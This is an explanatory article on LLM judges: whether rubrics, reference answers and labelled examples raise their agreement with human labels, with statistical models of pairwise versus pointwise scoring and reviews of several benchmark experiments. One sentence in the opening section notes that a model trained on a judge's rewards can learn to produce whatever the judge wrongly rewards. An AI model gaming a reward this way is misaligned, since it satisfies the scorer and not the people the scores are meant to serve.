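# Do rubrics and reference answers improve LLM judges, and why do they add little in pairwise comparison?

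## What an LLM judge does and what guidance can be added

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in response to a written prompt. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to evaluate answers written by other models or people. The prompt contains the original request, one or two answers, and an instruction to return a score or a choice. Many developers also add guidance, such as a list of criteria, a good answer to compare against, or a few pairs of answers labeled with the correct verdict. Guidance is meant to bring the judge's verdicts closer to those of a careful human grader.

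LLM judges became common because most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer. A program can check that 17 × 24 came out as 408, but not whether a travel blog post about Hawaii is good. Older automatic metrics, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text, do badly on such requests, and human graders are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested whether strong models could replace human graders. It introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, and compared the verdicts of models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 with about 3,000 votes from 58 human graders, most of them graduate students.

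LLM judges are now used mainly for benchmarking and training. In HealthBench, a test of medical chatbots, a judge marks answers in 5,000 conversations against 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians. A judge's mistakes in a benchmark can misrank models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found that judges' tendency to favour their own output shifted HealthBench scores by up to 10 points. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and shifts towards the kind of answer that earned more. A judge can supply the reward where no program can compute it, but the model can then learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards.

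### Measuring agreement

To test a judge, researchers need pairs of answers labeled to show which answer is better. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the votes of ordinary users, who asked two anonymous models to build a website and picked the version they preferred; its dataset has 6,858 pairs. Other benchmarks use labels from paid experts. A few don't rely on human opinion. For example, Pombal and colleagues used instructions that software can verify, such as a ban on commas.

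Agreement, which many papers call accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the verdict matches the label. For N pairs, with label zᵢ and verdict ẑᵢ on pair i,

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat z_i = z_i],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Much depends on ties. If the judge and the label can each be "A", "B" or "tie", random guessing scores about 33%; without ties it scores 50%. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with the human graders on 66% of votes with ties included and on 85% with ties left out. Two human graders agreed with each other on 63% and 81%. These human figures matter for everything that follows, because a judge can hardly be expected to match labels much better than one person matches another.

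Agreement also depends on which pairs the benchmark contains. In the same data, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% to nearly 100% as the gap in quality between the two competing models widened. The same judge may therefore agree with people much more or less often on a different set of pairs.

A second measure, order consistency, needs no labels. It is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict stays the same when the two answers swap places. Judges often have a position bias, favouring whichever answer comes first or, less often, second. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on pairs of very similar answers, which they made by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on only 65% of the pairs. Order consistency cannot replace agreement, because a judge can give the same wrong verdict in both orders.

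### Pairwise comparison and pointwise scoring

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described three types of LLM judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and assigns a score. In reference-guided grading, it also sees a reference solution. Zheng and colleagues noted that the types can be combined. Because a reference solution can be added to either of the first two kinds of prompt, it is clearer to treat the number of answers shown and the guidance given as separate choices.

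*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025), a study of a tool for writing evaluation criteria, calls single-answer grading "direct assessment". "Pointwise scoring" is a less ambiguous name, because "direct judging" in this literature means judging from the request and the answers alone, with no criteria and no reference.

A pointwise judge never compares anything, but its scores imply a preference. If it gives answers A and B the scores s(A) and s(B), the derived verdict is

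$$w(A,B) = \operatorname{sgn}\big(s(A) - s(B)\big),$$

where +1 means that A wins, −1 that B wins and 0 that they tie. Scores of 8 and 6 make A the winner. Scores of 7 and 7 make a tie, even if the judge would have picked a winner with both answers in view. Coarse scales produce many such ties, and the effect shows up in the MT-Bench results. With ties included, GPT-4's derived preferences matched the human votes 60% of the time, against 66% for its pairwise verdicts. With ties left out, both methods reached 85%.

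Pointwise scoring is also difficult because the judge has to apply the same standard in two separate runs, so that a 7 means the same for both answers. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem and, as Ashktorab and colleagues report from earlier work, picks up subtle differences better. But ranking 20 models on one question by comparing every pair takes 190 judgments, or 380 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, whereas pointwise scoring takes 20.

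Anyone who runs both orders also needs a rule for conflicting verdicts. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won both times. Pombal and colleagues also counted a win if an answer won one run and tied the other, and they recorded a tie if each answer won once. Small choices like this can change agreement even when the judge and its guidance stay the same.

### Forms of guidance

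An example from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,147 answer pairs with human-written criteria, helps distinguish the forms of guidance. A user wrote, "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". Answer A asks for the missing interest rate and gives no figure. Answer B assumes a rate of 3% and computes the savings. The human verdict favored A. Answer B's result depends on a rate the user never gave, which helps explain the verdict. With yearly compounding, 120,000 grows to about 291,000 in thirty years at 3% and to about 519,000 at 5%.

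In **direct judging**, the judge sees the user's question and two answers, and is asked to name the better one. It has to work out for itself what "better" means. It may notice that the question lacks a rate, or it may decide that the user wanted a number and that only B supplied one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used a baseline of this sort, with the instruction and two answers but no criteria. The default pairwise prompt of Zheng and colleagues asks the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. One study's unguided baseline can therefore contain what would count as a short rubric in another, which leaves less for a longer rubric to add.

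**Generic rubrics.** A rubric is a written list of criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes the rubric for a prompt x as a set, R(x) = {c₁, c₂, …, c_K}, where each c is one criterion. A generic rubric uses the same set for a whole class of prompts. For simple instructions, Jayarao and colleagues gave their judges a list covering instruction following, factuality, completeness, clarity and the soundness of any reasoning shown.

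Such a list does little to settle the savings question, because it names the considerations without ranking them. Completeness favours B, because it gives a result. Factuality favours A, because the list asks for statements that are not speculative. Another rubric by the same team, for harder instructions, gives credit to an answer that resolves an underspecified request sensibly and states its assumptions. If B states its 3% assumption, that criterion favours B, contrary to the human verdict.

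**Instance-specific rubrics.** Here someone writes the criteria for one particular prompt. The human annotators of Zhang and colleagues worked from the user's question without seeing either answer, and arrived at three checks:

- Does the response point out that key variables, such as the interest rate and the compounding frequency, are missing?
- Does it avoid a specific calculation from guessed parameters?
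- Does it ask the user for the missing information?

Answer A passes. Answer B guesses a rate and asks for nothing, so it fails the second and third checks. This rubric includes the decision that asking is better than guessing in this case, which appears in neither the question nor a generic list and leaves the judge little to decide.

According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), recent work increasingly replaces fixed rubrics with ones written for each instance, often by a model. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) instructs the model that writes its rubrics to tie every criterion to what the user asked and to leave out general writing advice. The model also sees a set of answers before writing the rubric, unlike the human annotators who wrote the savings rubric.

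A self-generated rubric is one that the judge writes itself. In the version that *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) uses as a baseline, the judge first reads only the user's prompt and writes four to seven questions, each of which it can check separately. It then compares the two answers against these questions. An instance-specific rubric can still be a poor one. For the savings question, Zhang and colleagues also show a model-written rubric that checks whether the mathematics is valid under the assumptions made. Under this rubric, A fails because it gives no number, and B wins.

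**Graded scales and checklists.** Rubrics also differ in how the judge marks each criterion. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the difference with terms from educational testing. An analytic rubric scores several dimensions separately, such as clarity from 1 to 5, so the judge has to decide how clear an answer must be to earn a 4. An atomic rubric breaks quality into statements that are either true or false of the answer, as in the three savings questions, so the judge only has to decide, for example, whether the answer asked for the rate.

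The marks then need to be combined. The simplest score for a checklist is the fraction of items passed, but designers can also weight the items. HealthBench weights its criteria, and some of them describe faults, so an answer that meets them loses points. A pairwise judge may instead read the rubric alongside both answers and return a single overall verdict without calculating a score. The verdict alone doesn't show how much each criterion counted.

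A **reference answer** is a presumably good answer that the judge is given as a standard. For the savings question, it might read, "I can work this out if you tell me the interest rate and how often it compounds." Answer A resembles it and B does not. The judge now has evidence that a good response asks for the rate. But the reference is only one example of a good answer, so the judge has to infer that asking for the rate is what matters, rather than the reference's brevity or tone. A rubric would state that requirement directly.

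Much then depends on who wrote the reference. If the writer of the savings reference had assumed 5% and given a figure, B would look like the closer match in form, though its number would be wrong by that reference. References can come from a human expert or a stronger model. Jayarao and colleagues, for example, gave small judges from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family references written by Anthropic's larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge can also write its own. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 do this for mathematics questions, where it had been accepting wrong answers to problems it could solve. Some requests have no usable reference at all, as Ashktorab and colleagues point out.

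**Labelled examples.** The prompt can also open with other requests, each with two answers and the correct verdict. Jayarao and colleagues tried three, five and seven of these. A helpful example here would show a user asking how long a drive will take without naming the destination, and a verdict for the answer that asks where they are going. The judge would have to apply the same principle to interest rates. Examples about poems would help little with this question, though they might still make the judge more consistent. In the test by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4's order consistency rose from 65% to 77.5% with three examples in the prompt. They warned that greater consistency may not mean greater accuracy, and that the longer prompts cost four times as much.

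### Reasoning before the verdict

Guidance changes what the judge reads, whereas letting it reason first changes how much text it produces, and so how much computation it does, before it answers. A judge that reasons about the savings question may discover the missing rate on its own, but it has received no new information or standard.

Guidance and reasoning are easy to confuse in an experiment, because a judge with a rubric tends to work through it in writing. An improvement might then come from the criteria or from the extra steps. Jayarao and colleagues separated the two by using models with a switch for explicit reasoning and turning it on and off while holding the content of the prompt fixed. Self-generated rubrics and reference answers are harder to classify. They look like guidance in the prompt, but all their content comes from the judge, so they are arguably closer to structured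 reasoning than to outside help.

Studies disagree about how much guidance helps a judge compare two answers side by side. In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found only marginal gains on pairs of websites and suggested that models have already learned to predict preferences. But human-written rubrics from Zhang and colleagues raised the agreement of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 57.3% to 82.5%.

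## What theory says guidance can add to a comparison

A rubric can help a judge that scores answers one at a time but do nothing for the same judge when it sees both answers together. A simple model of scoring shows how this can happen and what kind of rubric would still help a comparison.

### Anchoring

Suppose that the score a judge gives to answer A is the sum of three parts:

$$s_A = q_A + o_A + e_A$$

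Here $q_A$ is the quality of the answer, as the judge understands quality. The offset $o_A$ is how generous the judge happens to be in that call, a call being one run of the model. The noise $e_A$ covers everything else that goes wrong, such as an error the judge overlooks. If the judge scores answer B in a second call, the difference between the scores is

$$s_A - s_B = (q_A - q_B) + (o_A - o_B) + (e_A - e_B).$$

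The offsets come from different calls, so a weaker answer can win because its call happened to produce a higher offset. A pairwise prompt puts both answers in one call. If the judge then applies the same standard to both, $o_A$ equals $o_B$ and the offsets cancel. Each answer gives the judge a reference point for the other, so it no longer needs a definition of what a 7 means.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Let A be better than B by 0.5 points. Let the offset have a standard deviation (SD, roughly its typical distance from the average) of 1, and let the noise on each answer have an SD of 0.5. All these errors are independent and follow a bell curve. A then wins with probability

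$$P(\text{A wins}) = \Phi\left(\frac{q_A - q_B}{\sigma_d}\right),$$

where $\sigma_d$ is the SD of the difference and $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The square of $\sigma_d$, the variance, is the sum of the variances of the errors that don't cancel.

| Method | What the rubric does | Variance of the difference | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | no rubric | 1 + 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2.5 | 62% |
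| Pointwise | halves the offset SD | 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 | 69% |
| Pairwise | no rubric, or halves the offset SD | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 76% |
| Pointwise | halves the noise SD | 1 + 1 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 2.125 | 63% |
| Pairwise | halves the noise SD | 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 | 92% |

A rubric that only defines the grades more sharply adds 7 points to pointwise scoring and nothing to the comparison, because the comparison has already removed the error that the rubric would fix. A rubric that makes the judge read more carefully adds only 1 point to pointwise scoring, where the offsets mask most of the improvement, but 16 points to the comparison. The anchoring argument therefore implies that a rubric can still help in a pairwise prompt, but only by reducing the noise or changing what the judge measures. The argument fits a much-cited result from *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues,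 2025), where rubrics added about 2.5 points when the judge graded answers separately and about 1 point when it graded both in one call.

### Older models of comparison

Psychologists worked out this cancellation long before language models existed. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, considered people who compare things such as samples of handwriting. He assumed that a sample makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, and that people pick whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment. His law is

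$$S_A - S_B = x_{AB}\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 - 2r\,\sigma_A\sigma_B}.$$

$S_A$ and $S_B$ are the typical impressions made by samples A and B, and $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$ are the standard deviations of those impressions. $x_{AB}$ is the point on the bell curve that corresponds to the share of judgments in favour of A. The correlation $r$ measures how strongly the two impressions fluctuate together within one judgment.

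A shared offset raises $r$. In the example above, each answer has a total error variance of 1.25, and the offset accounts for 1 of that. If the answers share the offset, $r$ is 1/1.25 = 0.8 and the expression under the root is 0.5, which matches the table's value for a pairwise comparison without a rubric. If they don't share it, $r$ is 0 and the expression is 2.5.

Thurstone explained a positive $r$ in much the same way, saying that someone in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples. But he also noted that an unusually fine sample can make its neighbour look worse, which pushes $r$ below zero and adds to the error. For complex material such as handwriting, he thought it safe to set $r$ to zero. If that were also right for chatbot answers, comparing them side by side would not cancel any of the judge's error.

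The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a closely related model in 1952, which researchers now use widely to rank chatbots and train reward models. It replaces the bell curve with a logistic curve:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B)}}$$

The probability that A wins depends only on the difference between the strengths $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$. Strengths of 3 and 1 give A an 88% chance of winning, and so do strengths of 13 and 11. We therefore can't tell from comparisons, however many we collect, whether both answers are good or both are bad.

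*Paired Comparison Methods* (Bramley, 2007) describes how British exam boards checked that a grade from one board meant the same as a grade from another. Examiners used to judge whether each script was above or below a standard they had in mind, which worked only if they all had the same standard in mind. The boards later asked them which of two scripts was better. Following a 1978 paper by Andrich, Bramley models an examiner's impression of a script as its quality minus the examiner's severity plus random error. An examiner's severity is the same for both scripts, so it cancels when one impression is subtracted from the other.

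### Where the anchoring argument weakens

An examiner's severity is a lasting trait. If an LLM judge's severity were equally stable, it would cancel in pointwise scoring too, as long as the same judge scored both answers. For example, taking two points off every answer would not change their order. Only severity that varies between calls or between answers can distort the comparison.

That part may be small. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 LLM judges score student essays. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, their severity differed by as much as 219 points, yet their correlations with human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Each judge was fairly consistent when it scored the same essay again. An offset SD of 1, twice the noise, is therefore probably too large for two calls to the same model. With an SD of 0.25, pointwise agreement in the example would be 74%, 2 points below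 the comparison, so even a perfect definition of the scale could add at most 2 points. Repeated calls can miss some offsets, though. A judge might hold a long technical answer to a stricter standard every time it reads that answer alone. Its scores would look stable even though the two answers in a pair faced different standards.

Work on correcting judges' scores also separates the scale from the order. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) tested 17 methods for adjusting a judge's scores afterward. Fourteen produced statistically significant improvements over the raw scores, but the median rank correlation with human scores stayed at 0.494. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric in a similar way for search results. The judge ranked the documents for each query against one another, then answered five yes-or-no questions about each document, such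 as whether it directly answers the query. The method used these answers to put all queries on a common scale. It only shifted and stretched all of a query's scores together, so the order of documents within each query could not change. Across queries, the correlation between the mean score and the mean human grade rose from 0.538 to 0.795. The result illustrates the algebra, but it does not test what happens when the judge reads the rubric while comparing.

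Pairwise comparison can also outperform pointwise scoring for reasons unrelated to offsets. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), the judge's pointwise scores were so coarse that 67% of pairs tied. In a sample of 7,000 pairs given a pairwise prompt, 3,662 had tied scores but reference labels that favoured one answer, and the pairwise judge chose that answer 78.5% of the time. A finer scale, or a rubric that spreads the scores out, might separate some of these ties correctly without any anchoring. *Elo-Evolve* (2026) fitted Thurstone's model to a judge and estimated 4.5 times less noise in comparisons than in scores. But the scores in that test were almost unrelated to expert judgments, so the ratio is weak evidence about judges whose scores are reasonably good.

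Comparison also introduces position bias. *DIAL* (2026) models this bias by giving each judge a separate term for the order of the answers, and that term doesn't cancel. Suppose in the running example that the judge adds 0.5 points to whichever answer comes first. It is then right 92% of the time when the better answer comes first and 50% when it comes second, an average of 71% instead of 76%. A rubric that made the judge less sensitive to order could recover up to 5 percentage points of accuracy. In *PRISM* (2026), pairwise judgments ranked summaries slightly worse than pointwise scores did, with a mean rank correlation 0.077 lower. Averaging both orders only narrowed the gap to 0.052, so position bias can't be the whole explanation.

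The most important limit concerns $q$, because an LLM judge may not share the idea of quality behind the benchmark's labels. Bramley points out that paired comparison tolerates examiners of different severity but still requires them to share an idea of what makes a script good. If the judge's own standard favours the wrong answer in a pair by 0.5 points, pointwise scoring would be right 38% of the time and comparison only 24%, because removing the offset makes the judge apply that standard more consistently. A rubric that corrected the standard, and so changed the gap from −0.5 to +0.5, would raise the comparison's accuracy from 24% to 76%, far more than any improvement to the scale could.

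### Information the judge lacks

To correct a judge's standard, guidance has to tell the judge something, and information theory gives an exact way to say how much it can tell. Let $Z$ be the correct verdict. Let $X$ be everything the judge already has, which includes the request, the two answers and whatever it learned in training. Let $G$ be the guidance. Then

$$I(Z; X, G) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; G \mid X).$$

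The mutual information $I(Z;X)$ measures how much knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$. The last term is what the guidance adds for a judge that already has $X$.

If the judge writes the guidance itself, that term is zero. Such a rubric or reference answer depends only on $X$, and perhaps some randomness in the wording, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about $Z$ that $X$ did not contain. Guidance from a person, a stronger model or a document the judge has not seen can add information. It might state a fact, such as the correct result of a calculation. It might also state a priority that skill at arithmetic could not settle. In the savings question, for example, asking for the interest rate was better than guessing it under the human rubric.

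Guidance can help more when more pairs depend on a fact or priority the judge is missing. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a judge is right on 80% of ordinary pairs and guesses at random on pairs that depend on a convention it doesn't know. If those pairs make up a tenth of the benchmark, the judge agrees with the labels 77% of the time. Guidance that states the convention perfectly, so that the judge gets all of those pairs right, raises agreement to 82%. If they make up half the benchmark, the same guidance raises agreement from 65% to 90%. The same mechanism can therefore produce a gain of 5 points on one benchmark and 25 on another. This suggests looking for large gains on pairs whose labels follow a rule that a sensible outsider could not infer from the request.

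The inequality limits how well an ideal judge can do, and real judges, including people, do worse. In theory, numerical estimates contain everything a comparison does, since anyone can put the numbers in order. But Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, found that people made fewer errors when they compared directly. When asked about distances between cities, people got 17% of direct comparisons wrong, against 46% of comparisons derived from their own numerical estimates. The form of the question changed how they used what they knew, which Shah and colleagues explain by saying that people do not compare two things by first scoring each one.

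A self-generated rubric could do something similar for an LLM judge. If the rubric tells the judge to work out a mathematics problem first, the judge may stop accepting wrong answers to problems it can solve. In the anchoring model, this reduces noise. The less carefully a judge reasons without a rubric, the more it should benefit. When the labels depend on something the judge doesn't know, a self-generated rubric should help less than an equally well-written one from outside.

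In information theory, guidance cannot make an ideal judge worse. The term $I(Z;G \mid X)$ is never negative, because an ideal judge ignores useless guidance. If a rubric lowers a judge's agreement, the judge must have misread it or trusted it too much. Explaining such losses requires an account of how judges use criteria.

### Combining criteria

A rubric breaks one verdict into several smaller ones. Even if each is unreliable, their total may not be. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, by William Shen and colleagues at Meta, turns this idea into a limit on the error rate. Let the correct label $Y$ be +1 if the first answer is better and −1 if the second is. Criterion $k$ gives its own verdict, $\hat{Y}_k$. The combined verdict $\hat{Y}$ goes to the answer with the higher weighted total, and

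$$P(\hat{Y} \neq Y) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(w^\top\mu)^2}{w^\top\Sigma\,w}\right).$$

- $w$ is the list of weights, one for each criterion.
- $\mu$ is the list of edges. The edge $\mu_k$ is the average verdict of criterion $k$ when the correct label is +1. A criterion that is right 60% of the time and wrong 40% has an edge of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and a coin flip has an edge of 0.
- $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the noise, where the noise of criterion $k$ is $\hat{Y}_k - \mu_k Y$, the part of its verdict that the correct label doesn't explain. The matrix records how large each criterion's noise is and how far the criteria err together.

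The numerator is the square of the total weighted edge, and the denominator is the variance of the total weighted noise. If this variance depends on which answer is better, the bound uses the larger value. Shen and colleagues assume that every edge is positive, that no two criteria are perfectly correlated and that extreme errors are no more common than under a bell curve.

Nine criteria make a convenient illustration. If each is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a simple majority is right whenever five or more are:

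$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{9-k} \approx 0.73$$

So nine poor criteria together give a fairly accurate verdict, with an error rate of 27%. The bound is very loose here. It puts the error rate at no more than about 83%, and it takes about 35 such criteria before the bound falls below 50%, the error rate of a coin flip. The bound is useful for seeing which changes to a rubric should help, but not for predicting by how much.

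Correlation weakens the result quickly. Suppose that on 30% of pairs all nine criteria simply repeat one shared impression, which is itself right 60% of the time, and that on the other pairs they err independently. The correlation between any two is then 0.3, and the majority is right 69% of the time. At a correlation of 0.5 it is right 67% of the time. When $m$ criteria have equal weights, edges and noise, and every two of them have correlation $\rho$, the bound is the same as for

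$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, nine criteria are worth 2.6, and an endless list would be worth only 3.3. A rubric that asks about clarity, readability and organisation may be asking nearly the same question three times. Shen and colleagues therefore remove overlapping criteria and give less weight to those that vary together. They estimate the correlations from unlabeled answers, since the edges would require labels.

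Criteria that favor the worse answer more often than not do more damage. If three of the nine independent criteria are right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 58% of the time, which is worse than a single good criterion. The bound doesn't show this because it squares the total edge, so a negative total edge gives the same result as a positive one of equal size. The bound therefore depends on the assumption that the edges are positive, and a model that writes a rubric without knowing the benchmark's priorities may not meet it.

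A checklist should also be compared with the judge's direct verdict, not with a single criterion. In the anchoring example, the unguided comparison was right 76% of the time. A majority vote among nine independent criteria, each right 60% of the time, would be right only 73% of the time, even though every criterion is better than chance. A checklist should help most when quality depends on several distinct factors the judge would otherwise overlook or weigh badly.

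When a judge applies several criteria in one call, its judgments tend to share an overall impression, known as a halo. In a test by Sunkavalli, scoring each dimension of an essay in its own call halved this effect. But if the two answers are also judged in separate calls, the judge may apply a criterion more strictly to one than to the other, which reintroduces the offset. Comparing both answers on one criterion per call should in principle avoid both problems, but it takes nine calls instead of one.

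## Experiments that add a rubric to a pairwise prompt

The most direct way to measure what a rubric adds is to run the same judge on the same pairs with and without the rubric in the prompt. Rubrics that describe good work in general have usually changed the judge's agreement with the labels by a point or two. Agreement has changed much more when the rubric stated a rule that the labels followed and that the judge had not been applying by itself.

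### Web applications

Li and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind. Each of their 654 items contains a user's request, such as one for a book review page, and two attempts at it by different models. The judge reads the code of both attempts, plus a screenshot of each if it can process images. In the labels, 545 items have a winner and 109 are ties.

They compared three prompts:

- In direct judging, the judge gives its reasons and then names A, B or a tie.
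- With a graded scale, the judge scores both attempts from 1 to 5 on 13 criteria, which cover functionality, interface, code quality and interactivity. The attempt with the higher total wins if it leads by more than one point.
- With a rubric tree, the judge works through a list of requirements that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for that particular request. A tree has about 30 specific checks, for example that a review form has a field for the book's rating. For each check the judge decides which attempt does better, and a weighted share of the checks decides the winner.

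The graded scale made almost no difference. Agreement went from 70.0% to 70.2% for Claude Sonnet 4, from 68.7% to 70.3% for GPT-4.1, and from 66.7% to 67.1% for DeepSeek V3. When Li and colleagues ran each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties, the changes were −0.3, −0.5 and +0.2 points. Order consistency stayed between 83% and 90% with either prompt. The judges had plenty of room to improve, since the best of the 17 reached only 70.3%, compared with 84.6% for human experts.

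Li and colleagues also compared the graded scale with the rubric tree for eight judges, leaving out pairs that the annotators had called a tie. They did this in pairwise comparison and in single-answer grading, where the judge marks each check as passed or failed. The table gives agreement in percent.

| Judge | Pairwise, scale | Pairwise, tree | Single, scale | Single, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
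| GPT-4.1 | 83.5 | 81.3 | 69.7 | 74.5 |
| GPT-4o | 80.4 | 80.2 | 63.9 | 74.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 76.3 | 79.6 | 53.4 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 78.9 | 83.3 | 67.5 | 75.1 |
| Kimi K2 | 78.4 | 81.7 | 67.2 | 73.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 76.7 | 73.9 | 66.4 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78.2 | 76.9 | 61.7 | 73.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.8 | 78.4 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Average | 79.0 | 79.4 | 64.4 | 74.1 |

In single-answer grading every judge did better with the tree, by 9.7 points on average. In pairwise comparison three judges gained 3 or 4 points and five lost a little, for an average gain of 0.4. The tree shrank the advantage of seeing both attempts together from 14.7 points to 5.3. This is roughly what we would expect if the tree mainly fixes an inconsistent standard, because that inconsistency already cancels in a comparison. But the tree may also help single-answer grading because a pass rate over 30 checks produces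 fewer ties than a coarse score.

The small pairwise effect is harder to interpret because the prompts differ in more than their criteria. Only the two guided prompts tell the judge to ignore the order and length of the attempts. With the scale or the tree, a formula also picks the winner, so the judge can't decide that one broken feature outweighs ten tidy ones. The criteria could be improving the verdicts while the formula makes them worse, which would leave a small net effect.

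The test favoured the tree in one respect, because the annotators had the same trees when they labelled the pairs. But the annotators also had instructions to generally put working functions before looks, and to name a winner whenever they could see an important difference. The trees don't contain those priorities, so the judge never received the rule that would have settled many close calls. The formula even gives a page's static elements 1.5 times the weight of its interactive behaviour, though this doesn't directly contradict the annotators' instructions, because static elements include required content as well as appearance.

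### Answers in 47 language varieties

Whitehouse and colleagues tested human-written rubrics on 1,766 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties. One prompt, for example, asks how to request a second helping politely at a family gathering in a given country. Native speakers graded each answer from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities: fluency, tone, local tone or local accuracy. The rubric describes what each grade means for that quality and type of question. Without the rubric, the judge sees only the names of the five grades.

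In this experiment the judge grades both answers, in one call or separate calls, and the grades determine its preference. Ties are allowed, so random guessing scores about 33%.

| Judge | Together, no rubric | Change with rubric | Separately, no rubric | Change with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 54.1 | +3.1 | 33.5 | +7.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 59.2 | −0.1 | 43.3 | −1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6 | +0.9 | 38.3 | +1.6 |
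| Llama 3.3 70B | 56.3 | −1.0 | 34.5 | +2.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55.1 | +1.2 | 41.3 | +0.9 |
| o3 | 58.0 | +0.7 | 45.1 | −0.1 |
| GPT-4o | 56.9 | +1.1 | 37.6 | +5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 57.0 | +2.3 | 38.7 | +3.1 |
| Average | 55.8 | +1.0 | 39.1 | +2.4 |

The smallest judge, Qwen 3 4B, gained the most in both settings. Size explains little otherwise, since GPT-4.1 gained more than Llama 3.1 8B.

Showing the judge both answers at once added 16.7 points without a rubric, far more than the rubric added in either setting. With the rubric in both prompts, the gap between showing the answers together and separately was still 15.3 points, whereas the rubric tree had closed most of the corresponding gap on the web applications. One likely reason for the difference is that Whitehouse and colleagues' judges still gave each answer a single grade out of five, so many pairs graded separately would tie however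 well the judge understood the grades.

Labelled examples had a similar effect on separate grading. Three graded answers in the prompt taught the judges how to use the five-grade scale. Macro-F1, a measure of how well the judges identified each grade, rose by 4 points on average, but agreement on which answer was better rose by only 0.2 points.

### How small a gain these tests can detect

When the same judge sees the same pairs under two prompts, most pairs tell us nothing about the difference, because the judge is right both times or wrong both times. Only the pairs that it gets right under one prompt and wrong under the other count. If these make up a share δ of N pairs, and the two prompts are about equally good, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly

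$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{N}}.$$

Suppose δ is 12%. This is a guess, but a reasonable one for the web applications, where just swapping the two attempts changed 10% to 17% of verdicts. With 654 pairs, the margin is then about 2.7 points. Verdicts would change on about 78 pairs, and about 48 would have to change for the better and 30 for the worse before we could be fairly sure that the rubric helped at all. The gains of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.6 points from the graded scale are well inside the margin.

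The margin of error shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Reducing it to 1 point takes about 4,600 pairs, and an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 1 point would require about 9,400.

Researchers can also lose precision in the analysis by treating the two agreement rates as if they came from separate samples. For a judge at 70%, the margin would then be about 5 points. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), a study of checklists for judging single outputs, avoids this with an exact McNemar test, which uses only the verdicts that changed and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least that unevenly.

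If we treat the eight judges in each table as a sample, the average pairwise gain from the language rubrics has a 95% range of about 0 to 2 points. The range for the gain from the rubric tree over the graded scale is about −2 to 3 points. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because the judges all saw the same pairs, and an unusual set of pairs would skew all their results together. Even so, these experiments would very likely have detected a 10-point gain from the rubrics.

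### How wrong labels shrink a gain

The labels are sometimes wrong too, and this makes a useful rubric look less useful. Suppose that every pair has a true winner, that a share $q$ of the labels name it, and that the labels' errors have nothing to do with the judge's. A judge that picks the true winner with probability $a$ matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{measured agreement} = aq + (1-a)(1-q) = (1-q) + (2q-1)a.$$

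If 85% of labels are correct, $2q-1$ is 0.7, so a rubric that raises the judge's true accuracy by 5 points raises its measured agreement by only 3.5 points. A perfect judge would score 85%. Detecting the same true gain takes about twice as many pairs, because the measured gain shrinks while the number of changed verdicts stays the same.

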